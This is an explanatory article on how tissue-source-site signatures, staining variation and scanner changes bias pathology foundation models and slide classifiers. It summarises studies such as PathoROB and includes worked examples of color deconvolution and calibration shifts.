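Many pathology models are trained or tested on TCGA, whose slide names include a code for the tissue source site. Each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so an institution that contributed three cancers has three codes. A model that could infer the code from a slide's appearance could identify the cancer type without having learned anything about tumors. If it could infer only the institution, it could still rule out every cancer that the institution didn't supply.

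Of the five centers that de Jong and colleagues studied, only two supplied all five cancers, and only 20 of the 25 possible combinations of center and cancer existed. Even with equal numbers of tiles from each of the 20, *V* for the dataset, calculated from their list, is about 0.24. So a moderate link between center and cancer remained even in a sample designed to reduce it.

Concern about site signatures in pathology predates today's encoders. In 2021, *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues) examined how these signatures affect models' accuracy and bias. In 2023, *Biased data, biased AI* tested two networks on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from DenseNet121, which was trained only on non-medical images, identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from KimiaNet, which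 has the same structure but was trained to classify cancer types in TCGA, identified it with more than 86% accuracy.

KimiaNet may have identified institutions more accurately because it learned site signatures as shortcuts to the cancer type, or because it became better at recognizing cancers, which narrows down the institution since each one supplied only some cancer types. The two accuracy figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. DenseNet121's result is still informative because the network had no training on tissue, so its features weren't shaped by differences between TCGA's hospitals. The study also used the features for image search and warned that site patterns can interfere with such uses.

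### Errors that come from a tile's own center

De Jong and colleagues looked for the effect of the center in individual mistakes. They classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbors, so an error can be traced to the tiles that caused it. If the vote labels a breast tile as colon, the neighbors responsible are the colon tiles. The researchers then counted the colon tiles that came from the same center as the breast tile, which they called same-center confounders.

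The analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, the two cancers that all five centers had supplied. If the center had no influence on the embeddings, about one in five misleading neighbors would come from the tile's own center. The share was higher for every encoder. For Phikon-v2, it was above 95% among the closest misleading neighbors, so when a breast tile sat next to colon tiles in the embedding space, those colon tiles almost always came from the same center.

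This is good evidence that the center influences which mistakes occur, and the researchers found it without skewing the data. But the percentage doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, so an encoder can make few mistakes even if nearly all of them come from the center. Phikon-v2 had the most extreme share of same-center confounders, yet a linear classifier on its embeddings identified the cancer for 83.0% of tiles, the highest accuracy in the study.

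Phikon-v2 was also the best at identifying the center. Encoders that were good at identifying the center also tended to be good at classifying cancer types, which led de Jong and colleagues to ask whether some of the accuracy on cancer types came from center features. The center can't have contributed much on its own in this dataset, because the best guess from it would be right 25% of the time, no better than always answering "breast." It could still have helped in combination with the tissue, by ruling out cancers that a center hadn't supplied.

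Another explanation is that some encoders are better at recognizing individual slides. The paper doesn't specify whether tiles from one slide could appear in both the training and the test data. If they could, an encoder that placed tiles from the same slide close together would score well on both tasks, because those tiles have the same cancer and come from the same center.

### Experiments that skew the training data

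In an example from PathoROB, BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. This is the error expected for tumors from hospital B in the two-hospital table. A single tile doesn't show how often such errors occur. The preprint of *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* calls them "clinical blunders" and reports that more robust encoders considerably reduced the risk.

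PathoROB measures the loss more systematically, with the skewed training sets and balanced tests that Grisi and colleagues later used to check their margin. It reports the average performance drop, which is the mean relative change in accuracy compared with training at *V* = 0.

Grisi and colleagues point out a weakness in this summary. With two classes, a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% both count as a drop of 16.7%. But the first fall leaves the classifier no better than chance, while the second leaves it with about two thirds of its original advantage over chance. They therefore measure the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance and average it over the whole range of *V*.

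They also applied this measure to their four slide-level encoders, using the task of detecting cancer in prostate biopsies from two hospitals, Karolinska in Sweden and Radboud. Each training pool contained 400 slides, and the researchers raised *V* in steps of 0.1. They tested the classifiers on balanced slides from both hospitals and on 324 biopsies from a third center, which serves a Middle Eastern population.

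| Slide-level encoder | Change at the two training hospitals | Change at the outside center |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

Prov-GigaPath lost about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy at the hospitals it had trained on, averaged over all levels of skew. The loss under the strongest skew was presumably larger, because the average includes levels with little or no skew. MOOZY lost the least, but its pretraining included slides from the same public prostate collection, which may have helped.

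Results from the outside center also reflect differences other than the shortcut. Prov-GigaPath's classifier was only 54.8% accurate there even without any skew in training, so the shortcut could not lower its accuracy much further.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problem persists when a network combines tile embeddings into a slide diagnosis. They tested six tile encoders on four tasks, each with two classes and two hospitals. They varied the link between class and hospital in the training slides across five levels of *V*, from 0 to 1, while the test slides had no such link. Accuracy fell across encoders and tasks as the link in training grew stronger.

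They summarize each result as the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against *V*. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows this area, in percent, for ABMIL, a method that computes a weighted average of a slide's tile embeddings.

| Encoder | Skin: benign or malignant | Lymph node: metastasis or none | Breast: ductal or lobular | Lung: adenocarcinoma or squamous |
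|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

A low value can mean either that the shortcut did a lot of damage or that the classifier was weak to begin with. For example, a classifier whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% scores 70, the same as one that stays at 70% throughout. For the breast task, the full curves help distinguish the two. CONCH and KEEP, both trained on images and text, remained accurate even at high *V*, while most other combinations became much less accurate.

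Training on text didn't protect KEEP on lymph nodes, where it scored lowest of the six with ABMIL. This task may be so difficult because a metastasis can fill only a few tiles, while the hospital's staining and scanner affect every tile. The method of combining tiles also mattered somewhat, with ABMIL scoring 1.18 points higher on average than TransMIL, a more complex method that also models how tiles relate to each other.

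The small datasets limit what these experiments can show. The breast task had only 39 slides of the lobular type, 18 from one hospital and 21 from the other. At *V* = 1, all the lobular slides in a training set must come from the same hospital, so there are at most 21 to learn from. Classifiers trained on larger collections may rely less on the shortcut, although it would be just as predictive in a larger collection with the same imbalance.

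### How strong is the link in ordinary data?

The experiments above show that a strong link between hospital and diagnosis can damage predictions, but not how often clinical datasets contain such a link. Carretero and colleagues published the number of slides per class and hospital for their original data, without any added skew. From these counts, *V* is about 0.03 for both the skin and the lymph node slides and about 0.07 for both the breast and the lung slides. The weakest skew they added, 0.25, was more than three times the largest of these values.

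These low values may not be typical. The researchers kept only two hospitals per dataset, and each had to supply both classes for the experiment to work. A developer who collects tumors from a cancer center and normal tissue from a screening program could easily get a *V* above 0.5. None of the studies discussed here measures the link in a dataset used to train a clinical product.

Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. The nine-slide prostate study by Ebbert and Della Corte tests for this with PANDA-PLUS-Bench, a benchmark of 2,770 tiles, all from Radboud. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by its Gleason patterns. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 is especially important because doctors use it to help decide whether to monitor the cancer or treat it.

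The researchers classified each tile by a vote among its five nearest neighbors. They took these neighbors from the same slide in one test and only from the remaining eight slides in the other.

| Encoder | Accuracy with neighbors from the same slide | Accuracy with neighbors from other slides |
|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% |
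| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% |
| UNI2 | 71.5% | 47.6% |

Accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower when the neighbors came from other slides, even though far more were available. Most errors involved the boundary between patterns 3 and 4. The encoders separated benign tissue from tumor more reliably. Results also varied widely between slides. Accuracy on the median slide was roughly 70 to 80%, so a few very poor results must have pulled the averages down.

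Pattern 4 makes up half of all the tiles. Based on the published counts, always answering "pattern 4" would average about 46% across the nine slides, and Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 barely beat that. HistoEncoder did clearly better, but it was the only encoder given 512 by 512 pixel tiles. Its tiles covered about five times as much tissue as the others', which could explain part of its lead.

Ebbert and Della Corte interpret the gap between the two columns as a sign that encoders capture features of individual slides. This fits their finding that embeddings reveal which slide a tile came from, but the gap has other causes too. Tiles from the same slide often show the same tumor, so they resemble each other for biological reasons. The mix of patterns also differs between slides. Always choosing each slide's most common pattern, without using the image, would average about 55%, 9 points more than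 always answering "pattern 4."

The benchmark shows that a test can overstate accuracy when tiles from the same slide appear in both the training and test data, but it can't reveal a hospital shortcut. Ebbert and Della Corte cite Bussola and colleagues, who found that putting tiles from the same patient in both sets inflated performance estimates by up to 41%.

Winning entries in the larger PANDA competition, which supplied these slides, scored lower at new hospitals. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, their scores on a measure of agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect, fell from above 0.93 in the competition to 0.862 and 0.868 on separate cohorts from the United States and Europe. Ebbert and Della Corte suspect that slides from the same patient in both training and test data inflated the competition results. Hospital shortcuts could also have contributed, as could differences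 in patients and in how pathologists assigned the grades, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

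## How much do staining differences alone change predictions?

When a classifier does worse at a new hospital, staining is only one possible cause, since the scanners and patients usually differ too. To isolate the effect of staining, researchers have to change it while keeping the tissue the same. They can recolor a scanned slide in software, or cut neighboring sections from one tumor and have different laboratories stain them. One large study from 2026 recolored slides, and another used neighboring sections for part of its work. Both tested encoders and the slide classifiers built on them, but not pathology assistants.

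### How dyes absorb light

To recolor a slide realistically, software has to estimate how much of each dye every pixel contains. Brightness doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of dye. If one layer of dye lets half the light through, a second layer lets through half of what remains, so twice the dye passes a quarter of the light. A logarithm turns these repeated halvings into sums. The optical density of a pixel is

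*OD* = −log<sub>10</sub>(*I* / *I*<sub>0</sub>)

where *I*<sub>0</sub> is the light that enters the tissue and *I* is the light that comes out. A dye that passes half the light has an optical density of 0.301, and twice as much of it has an optical density of 0.602. Where hematoxylin and eosin overlap, their optical densities add in the same way.

A camera records red, green and blue light separately, so each dye has three optical densities, and their proportions determine its color. *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution* (Ruifrok and Johnston, 2001) reports optical densities of 0.18 for red, 0.20 for green and 0.08 for blue in a sample stained only with hematoxylin, and 0.01, 0.13 and 0.01 for eosin. Eosin looks pink because it absorbs mostly green light.

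Suppose these measurements each represent one unit of dye, and a pixel contains two units of hematoxylin and three of eosin:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hematoxylin, 2 units | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Eosin, 3 units | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| **Total optical density** | **0.39** | **0.79** | **0.19** |
| Light that passes through | 41% | 16% | 65% |

Color deconvolution runs this calculation backward. It starts from the totals and solves for the unknown amounts of hematoxylin (*h*) and eosin (*e*):

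0.18*h* + 0.01*e* = 0.39

0.20*h* + 0.13*e* = 0.79

The solution is *h* = 2 and *e* = 3, which also fits the blue channel. Ruifrok and Johnston designed the method for three dyes, using a matrix whose inverse gives all three amounts at once. With only two dyes, software can use the third dimension to capture any color that neither dye accounts for.

Once the software has calculated the amounts, it can change them and recompute the pixel's color, leaving the nuclei and glands where they were. Increasing *h* by half simulates a slide with more hematoxylin, while replacing eosin's three values simulates an eosin of a different shade.

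### Estimating the dye colors from the slide

Dye colors vary between slides, so one fixed set of values won't suit them all. In *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues therefore estimated the dye colors from each image.

Their method treats a pixel's three optical densities as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The arrow's length depends on the amount of dye and its direction depends on the color. A pixel can't contain a negative amount of dye, so every mixture of hematoxylin and eosin points somewhere between the directions of the two pure dyes. The pure dyes should therefore lie at the edges of the spread. The method finds them in four steps:

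1. It converts the pixels to optical density and discards those below 0.15, which contain almost no dye.
2. It finds the flat plane that best fits the remaining pixels, with a technique called singular value decomposition, and projects them onto it.
3. It measures the angle of each pixel's arrow within that plane.
4. It takes the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as the directions of the two dyes. Using percentiles keeps a few noisy pixels from deciding the result.

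The method measures each dye's strength as the 99th percentile of its amounts in pixels where that dye predominates. When Macenko and colleagues tried it on twelve skin slides, the dye colors were similar but distinct for each slide. The estimate requires the image to have some pixels close to each pure dye. It also assumes two dyes, and results with three or more were sometimes inconsistent.

Researchers mostly use Macenko's method to make slides look alike, but the same calculation can make them look different on purpose.

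### A stress test on 306 classifiers

Schoenpflug and colleagues built such a test in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*. Their classifiers predict microsatellite instability (MSI), a defect in DNA repair, from slides of colorectal cancer. Laboratories normally detect MSI with a DNA test or antibody stains. The defect itself isn't visible on an H&E slide, but it tends to occur with visible features such as immune cells within the tumor and pools of mucus.

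In the first step of the protocol, the researchers chose realistic targets from PLISM, a dataset of 46 tissue types with many combinations of staining and scanner. They excluded two staining conditions in which sections sat in hematoxylin overnight, leaving 11 conditions and seven scanners, or 77 combinations. From these they chose the weakest and strongest staining, plus one combination in which the two dyes had especially similar colors and one in which the colors were especially distinct. The strongest target had 4.7 times as much hematoxylin and 3.2 times as much eosin as the weakest.

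In the second step, they used Macenko's method to estimate the dye colors and strengths of each test slide from ten of its tiles. The test slides came from 738 SurGen patients. In the third step, they recolored every slide to match each target and ran the classifiers again. The strong and weak targets changed only the amounts of dye, and the other two changed only the dye colors. The targets aren't exaggerated, because SurGen's own slides covered nearly the same range of strengths and a wider range of color differences.

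The researchers trained 300 of the classifiers on 600 colorectal slides from TCGA, and the other six were already public. They used ABMIL to combine the tile embeddings and built 100 classifiers on each of three encoders: UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2. They varied the random starting values and the split between training and validation patients, and left out up to ten institutions, to imitate the choices of different developers.

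Each classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a random slide with MSI higher than a random slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows, in hundredths, how much the simulated stains changed the AUC.

| Simulated staining | Median change | Largest fall for any classifier | Classifiers that did best here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.50 | −4.50 | 30 |
| Strong | +0.12 | −4.36 | 127 |
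| Distinct dye colors | −0.07 | −3.17 | 51 |
| Similar dye colors | −0.57 | −7.78 | 33 |

The remaining 65 classifiers did best on the original slides. Even a large change in staining shifted the typical classifier's AUC by little more than 0.005, but a few classifiers lost much more. Similar dye colors were the most harmful, perhaps because they reduce the contrast between nuclei and the surrounding tissue.

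Recoloring all the slides to one target also makes them more uniform, which could help a classifier. Uniformity can't fully explain why strong staining did so well, because recoloring to weak staining also made the slides more uniform but usually lowered the AUC.

Schoenpflug and colleagues measured robustness as the gap between a classifier's highest and lowest AUC across the original slides and the four simulations. The gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, while AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. More accurate classifiers tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was only −0.28, so accuracy accounts for about 8% of the variation in robustness. A developer who picks the most accurate classifier could easily pick one that isn't robust.

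Ten classifiers had both an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Seven used UNI2-h, two used H-Optimus-1, and one was a public model built on an older encoder, CTransPath. None used Virchow2. The UNI2-h classifiers in this group had gaps of 0.009 to 0.013, about half those of the other three. The researchers selected these ten using the same patients whose results they reported, so luck could explain part of the apparent lead.

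AUC can also stay the same when individual predictions change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a laboratory calls every slide above 0.5 positive, and darker staining raises every score by 0.2. The order and the AUC stay the same, but every slide that had scored between 0.3 and 0.5 now counts as positive. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge that a stable AUC doesn't guarantee stable scores. A laboratory that wants to use a fixed cutoff would have to count how many slides cross it when the staining changes.

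### What simulated staining leaves out

The simulation changes only the color and amount of dye. It leaves out many other ways real slides differ, including fixation time, section thickness, rinsing and drying of the tissue, folds, bubbles, focus and image compression. It also handles blood, dead tissue and heavily pigmented areas poorly, because their colors don't fit a mixture of hematoxylin and eosin.

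In the laboratory, changing one dye can also change the other. Ruifrok and Johnston stained lung sections with hematoxylin, then repeatedly added and removed eosin. Measured hematoxylin fell whether eosin increased or decreased, and they concluded that the water-based solutions had washed some of it out. Software can change eosin alone, which isolates its effect but may produce stain combinations that a laboratory wouldn't.

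The optical model behind color deconvolution is also approximate, because optical density is exactly proportional to the amount of dye only at a single wavelength, and each channel of a color camera covers a band of wavelengths. The dye first removes the wavelengths it absorbs best, so adding more has less effect on the remaining light, and the dye's apparent color shifts as staining gets stronger. Haub and Meckel (2015), in *A Model based Survey of Colour Deconvolution in Diagnostic Brightfield Microscopy*, calculated the resulting error for hematoxylin combined with a brown dye. With daylight-like illumination and a standard color camera, estimates of medium and high concentrations were off by more than 50% on average. Using separate red, green and blue LEDs reduced the errors about tenfold.

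Those figures don't transfer directly to Schoenpflug's test because the dyes and cameras differ, and because some of the error should cancel when software uses the same assumption to separate and recombine the dyes. But a simulated dark slide keeps the dye's original color, which would change slightly on a slide that was really darker.

The simulation doesn't fully separate staining from scanning either, because each PLISM target reflects both a scanner and a staining protocol. In PLISM, dye strength varied slightly more between scanners than between staining conditions, but the angle between the two dye colors varied more between staining conditions (standard deviation 3.7°) than between scanners (1.9°).

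### Why Virchow2 ranks lower in this test

Schoenpflug and colleagues were surprised that UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than Virchow2, which does better in tests of robustness across hospitals, such as PathoROB. Their test differs from those in the variation it covers, the task and the classifier.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* lists surgical technique, laboratory procedures and scanner hardware among the technical features that models can pick up, so an encoder could handle dye colors well and still strongly encode which hospital a slide came from. Plismbench helps to check this explanation by measuring, on real PLISM images, how similar an encoder's embeddings are when the same tissue has different staining, a different scanner or both. *Atlas 2* reports Plismbench scores of 52.2 out of 100 for H-Optimus-0, 46.4 for Virchow2 and 36.0 for UNI2-h.

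H-Optimus-0, the predecessor of H-Optimus-1, trails Virchow2 on all three PathoROB datasets in the same report but beats it on Plismbench, so the kind of variation may well matter for this family of encoders. That difference doesn't explain the result for UNI2-h, whose embeddings change more than Virchow2's even when the tissue is the same. Plismbench also includes scanner changes, so a test with staining changes alone might rank the encoders differently.

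The difference in tasks could explain more, since PathoROB tests tumor and tissue types, whereas MSI has subtler signs. If an encoder represents these signs strongly, slides with and without MSI get scores that are further apart, and the same change in color is less likely to reverse their order. On the original SurGen slides, the median AUC was 0.881 for UNI2-h, 0.865 for H-Optimus-1 and 0.856 for Virchow2. *Atlas 2* reports a similar order for predicting MSI in a different collection of colon tumors, with 0.890 for UNI2-h, 0.871 for H-Optimus-0 and 0.859 for Virchow2. UNI2-h may therefore be robust here because it is good at this task, even though its embeddings are less stable overall.

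The results within each encoder partly support this. Among the 100 UNI2-h classifiers, the correlation between AUC and the robustness gap was −0.51, so the more accurate ones tended to be more robust. The correlation was weaker for Virchow2 (−0.36) and not statistically significant for H-Optimus-1.

The trained classifier also matters. The public model in the top ten uses CTransPath, which Schoenpflug and colleagues describe as a less robust encoder, yet it ranked among the top three for both accuracy and robustness. Its developers trained it on more than 13,000 patients from 16 groups and used TransMIL instead of ABMIL to combine the tiles. The extra patients or TransMIL could have made up for the encoder's weakness, but we can't tell which from a single model.

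With 100 classifiers per encoder, an unlucky training run can't explain Virchow2's result. But the researchers used the same training settings for all three encoders, and those settings may suit some better than others. For UNI2-h at least, the task and the classifier seem a more likely explanation than the kind of variation. Testing PathoROB's tissue types under the simulated stains, with the same kind of classifier, would help settle the question.

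### Sarcomas stained in many hospitals

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real stains to study 14 diagnoses, all either sarcomas (rare cancers of soft tissue and bone) or tumors that resemble them. They used seven models: four tile encoders (Google's Path Foundation, UNI2, CONCHv1.5 and Virchow), two slide-level encoders (TITAN and PRISM), and ResNet50, an older type of network not pretrained on other pathology collections.

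They trained a classifier for each model on 835 slides that the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in London (RNOH) had stained and scanned on an Aperio scanner. They then tested the classifiers on 280 more slides from the same laboratory and on 813 slides stained in many institutions, all scanned on Aperio machines. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses. The last column shows whether adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set significantly improved accuracy on the outside slides.

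| Model | RNOH slides | Slides from many institutions | Difference in points | Significant gain from 121 added slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | −6.2 | No |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | −6.3 | No |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | −7.1 | No |
| UNI2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | −9.7 | Yes |
| CONCHv1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | −17.4 | Yes |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | −17.5 | Yes |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | −35.5 | Yes |

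All seven models did significantly worse on the slides from many institutions. They still recognized synovial sarcoma and desmoid fibromatosis well, but did worst on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma. CONCHv1.5 lost far more accuracy than Virchow or UNI2, although it has a higher average PathoROB index, which measures resistance to hospital signatures. A high index evidently doesn't guarantee stable accuracy on a difficult new task.

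These losses can't be attributed to staining alone. The two test sets came from different patients, and the outside hospitals may also have fixed and cut the tissue differently. RNOH is a specialist center, so cases from elsewhere may have been harder to diagnose. Both test sets were scanned with the same scanner model, so a change of scanner model didn't cause the losses.

The 121 added slides significantly helped the four models that had lost the most, and improved results for the two weakest diagnoses. On RNOH's own slides, accuracy fell slightly for Path Foundation, UNI2 and CONCHv1.5. Chai and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of stains, which is plausible, but the added slides also enlarged the training set by 14%. Adding 121 more RNOH slides instead would have shown how much of the gain came from having more examples.

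The study's most controlled staining experiment used one tumor for each diagnosis. The researchers cut neighboring sections from a single block of tissue and sent them to 30 British hospitals, which each stained them using their usual protocol. RNOH then digitized the returned slides on Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech scanners, producing 1,243 images. Chai and colleagues used these images to compare colors and embeddings, but took their accuracy figures from other slides.

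The dye colors grouped mainly by scanner and much less by staining hospital. In PLISM, staining had more influence than the scanner on the angle between the dyes. Both findings can be right, because a scanner that shifts both dyes in the same direction changes their colors but barely changes the angle between them.

The researchers also plotted the embeddings of UNI2 and TITAN in two dimensions. Both sets of embeddings formed clear groups by diagnosis but no visible groups by staining hospital. The grouping by diagnosis is not very informative, because each diagnosis was represented by neighboring sections of one patient's tumor, which would look alike anyway. The absence of groups by hospital is more informative, because 30 laboratories had stained nearly identical tissue. However, a two-dimensional plot can miss smaller shifts that would affect a classifier.

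To test the scanner's effect separately, Chai and colleagues took eight cases per diagnosis, all stained at RNOH, and scanned each slide on all three scanners. They trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested all of them on the 280 Aperio slides. CONCHv1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 were noticeably less accurate after training on Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech images, while UNI2 and TITAN stayed accurate with all three scanners. Many of the training cases came from the same collection as the test slides, and any slide in both sets would have favored the classifiers trained on Aperio images.

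The researchers repeated the experiment with one, two, four and six cases per diagnosis. TITAN exceeded 75% accuracy with a single case, and most of the pretrained models passed 80% with eight. Matching the scanner to the one used for the test slides helped at every sample size.

Virchow had the smallest loss on slides from many institutions but was sensitive to the change of scanner. UNI2's embeddings formed a separate group for each scanner within each diagnosis, yet its classifiers remained accurate whichever scanner they were trained on. This is consistent with the scanner shifting the embeddings mostly at right angles to the classifier's weights.

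## What changes when the same slide is scanned on another machine?

A laboratory that replaces its scanner changes every image its models receive. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to scan the same glass slide on both machines. The tissue and dye stay the same, so any change in a model's output must come from the optics, the sensor, the color processing, the compression or the focus. Chai and colleagues rescanned slides in their sarcoma study mainly to train a separate classifier for each scanner. Most of the studies below instead compare one model's outputs across several scans of the same slide.

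Hou and Huang (2026) note in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* that rescanning a slide doesn't cover variation in staining, cutting or slide preparation. Rescanning comparisons also need a baseline, because a single machine can produce slightly different images of the same slide on two runs. The evidence here comes from encoders, slide classifiers, and networks that detect cells or outline tissue, but not from pathology assistants.

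### Two datasets of matched images

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 H&E slides on five machines from four manufacturers. They aligned the scans and cropped the same ten regions from all five scans of each slide, which gave 480 regions in five versions each.

Their first analysis shows why the pairing matters. When they plotted the brightness and contrast of all the images together, the scanners overlapped heavily. They then calculated how much each region's values on the other scanners differed from its values on a reference scanner, the Aperio AT2. All but one of the scanners then separated clearly by color. They also separated in the features of a ResNet50 network trained on ordinary photographs. If brightness varies by 100 units between regions and a scanner adds 5, those 5 units are lost in the overall spread but obvious when the same region is compared across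 scanners.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a network to outline cancer and the tissue around it, using images from two of the five scanners. They compared its outlines on different scans of the same region with the Dice score, which is 100 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The score averaged 84.9 across the ten pairs of scanners and was 75.6 for the worst pair. SCORPION has no repeat scans from the same machine, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement would occur without changing scanners.

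PLISM, the dataset that supplied the staining targets for the simulated stains, varies both the stain and the scanner. In *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) put small samples of 46 tissue types on each slide. They stained 13 slides, each in a different way, and scanned each one on seven scanners, which gave 91 whole-slide images. Most of the stains come in pairs that use the same type of hematoxylin. For each type, the researchers picked the staining conditions in which the two dyes looked most alike and most different, so PLISM deliberately covers a wide range of stains.

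PLISM isolates the effect of the scanner much better than the effect of the stain. Images with the same stain but different scanners show the same physical section, while images with different stains show neighboring sections, which have similar tissue but not exactly the same cells. Even after alignment, matching points in neighboring sections were a median of 43 µm apart, which is a large error for a 224-pixel tile that is about 56 µm wide at 40x and 112 µm at 20x.

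### Finding the same tile in another scan

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a method for modifying encoders, and also tests seven unmodified encoders on PLISM. The researchers chose 256 locations on the slide. They took a tile from one scan and found the tile with the most similar embedding among the 256 in another scan. The encoder succeeded if both tiles came from the same location. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

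| Unmodified encoder | Correct match, different scanner | Correct match, different stain |
|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 97.8% | 83.0% |
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 76.1% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 86.8% | 68.2% |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| Virchow2 | 85.4% | 69.6% |
| Virchow | 75.8% | 59.7% |
| Midnight-12k | 75.2% | 56.0% |

Every encoder did worse across stains than across scanners, partly because the stains were compared on neighboring sections, which contain different cells and align less exactly, although the SPECTRA researchers used a version of PLISM that the company Owkin had realigned. The test also included the two overnight hematoxylin stains that *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* left out as unrealistically intense. Going by the list of conditions, 46 of the 171 stain pairs involve at least one of them.

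A wrong match doesn't mean a wrong diagnosis, because an encoder can recognize the tissue and still pick the wrong tile. With 46 tissue types and 256 locations, many tiles closely resemble others on the same slide.

The ranking also differs from PathoROB's. Phikon-v2 matches tiles across scanners as well as Virchow2 does, but it has one of the lowest PathoROB indices and Virchow2 has one of the highest. Across the seven encoders, the rank correlation between scanner matching and the PathoROB index reported in the same paper is about −0.3, but seven encoders are too few to establish a negative relationship.

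The two tests can disagree because they search different sets of tiles. Suppose two tiles have the embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 0), and a second scanner adds 3 to the second number of each. The PLISM test compares the first tile only with tiles from the second scanner, (1, 3) and (2, 3). The correct match is 3 away and the wrong one is about 3.16 away, so the encoder succeeds. PathoROB searches tiles from all hospitals together, so the nearest neighbor is the different tile from the same source, at (2, 0), which is 1 away. A shift that affects every tile equally can therefore lower an encoder's PathoROB index much more than its PLISM score.

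### The same ranking with different scores

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, studied how changing the scanner affects predictions. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital, one per patient, on five machines. Two were Hamamatsu scanners of the same model, which provided a baseline, and the others were a Philips and two Grundium models. The researchers extracted all tiles at the same resolution and tested 13 pathology encoders and a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs.

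In the first test, the tile embeddings of each slide were averaged and matched to the nearest neighbor among the scans from another machine. Between the Philips and the Grundium Ocus20, the nearest neighbor was the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two Hamamatsu machines, almost every match was correct with every encoder, so rescanning alone can't explain the failures.

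The distance between two scans of the same slide is a poor measure of robustness on its own. ResNet50 had the smallest average distance between such scans but was among the worst at matching them, because it placed all slides close together.

The researchers then trained slide classifiers on breast cancers from TCGA to predict tumor grade and three markers that guide treatment: the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and the protein HER2. They applied these classifiers to all five sets of scans. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks patients, stayed largely stable across scanners. The clearest exception was tumor grade, where most encoders did worse on images from the Ocus20.

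The predicted probabilities were less stable. For most pairs of scanners, probabilities for the same slides were systematically higher with one machine than with the other. The two Hamamatsu machines agreed almost perfectly.

As with the darker staining described earlier, a uniform rise in scores can change decisions but not the AUC. For example, if a clinic treats patients whose predicted probability of a high-grade tumor is at least 0.50, and a new scanner raises every score by 0.10, the clinic would also treat patients who would have scored at least 0.40 but below 0.50 on the old scanner.

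| Patient | True grade | Old scanner | New scanner | Treatment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | No → no |
| B | Low | 0.38 | 0.48 | No → no |
| C | Low | 0.44 | 0.54 | **No → yes** |
| D | High | 0.42 | 0.52 | **No → yes** |
| E | High | 0.61 | 0.71 | Yes → yes |
| F | High | 0.83 | 0.93 | Yes → yes |

The high-grade patient has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one high-grade and one low-grade patient, all except D and C, so the AUC is 8/9 = 0.89 on both scanners. But the decision changes for two of the six patients. With the new scanner, the clinic detects D's high-grade tumor, which it missed with the old one, but also treats C unnecessarily.

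The average score rises from 0.48 to 0.58 on the new scanner, although half of the patients have high-grade tumors in both cases. The new scores therefore overstate the risk and are less well calibrated than the old ones. Raising the threshold to 0.60 for the new scanner would restore all the old decisions. A single correction like this works only if the scores shift together, because uneven shifts can change the order of the slides, which a new threshold can't undo.

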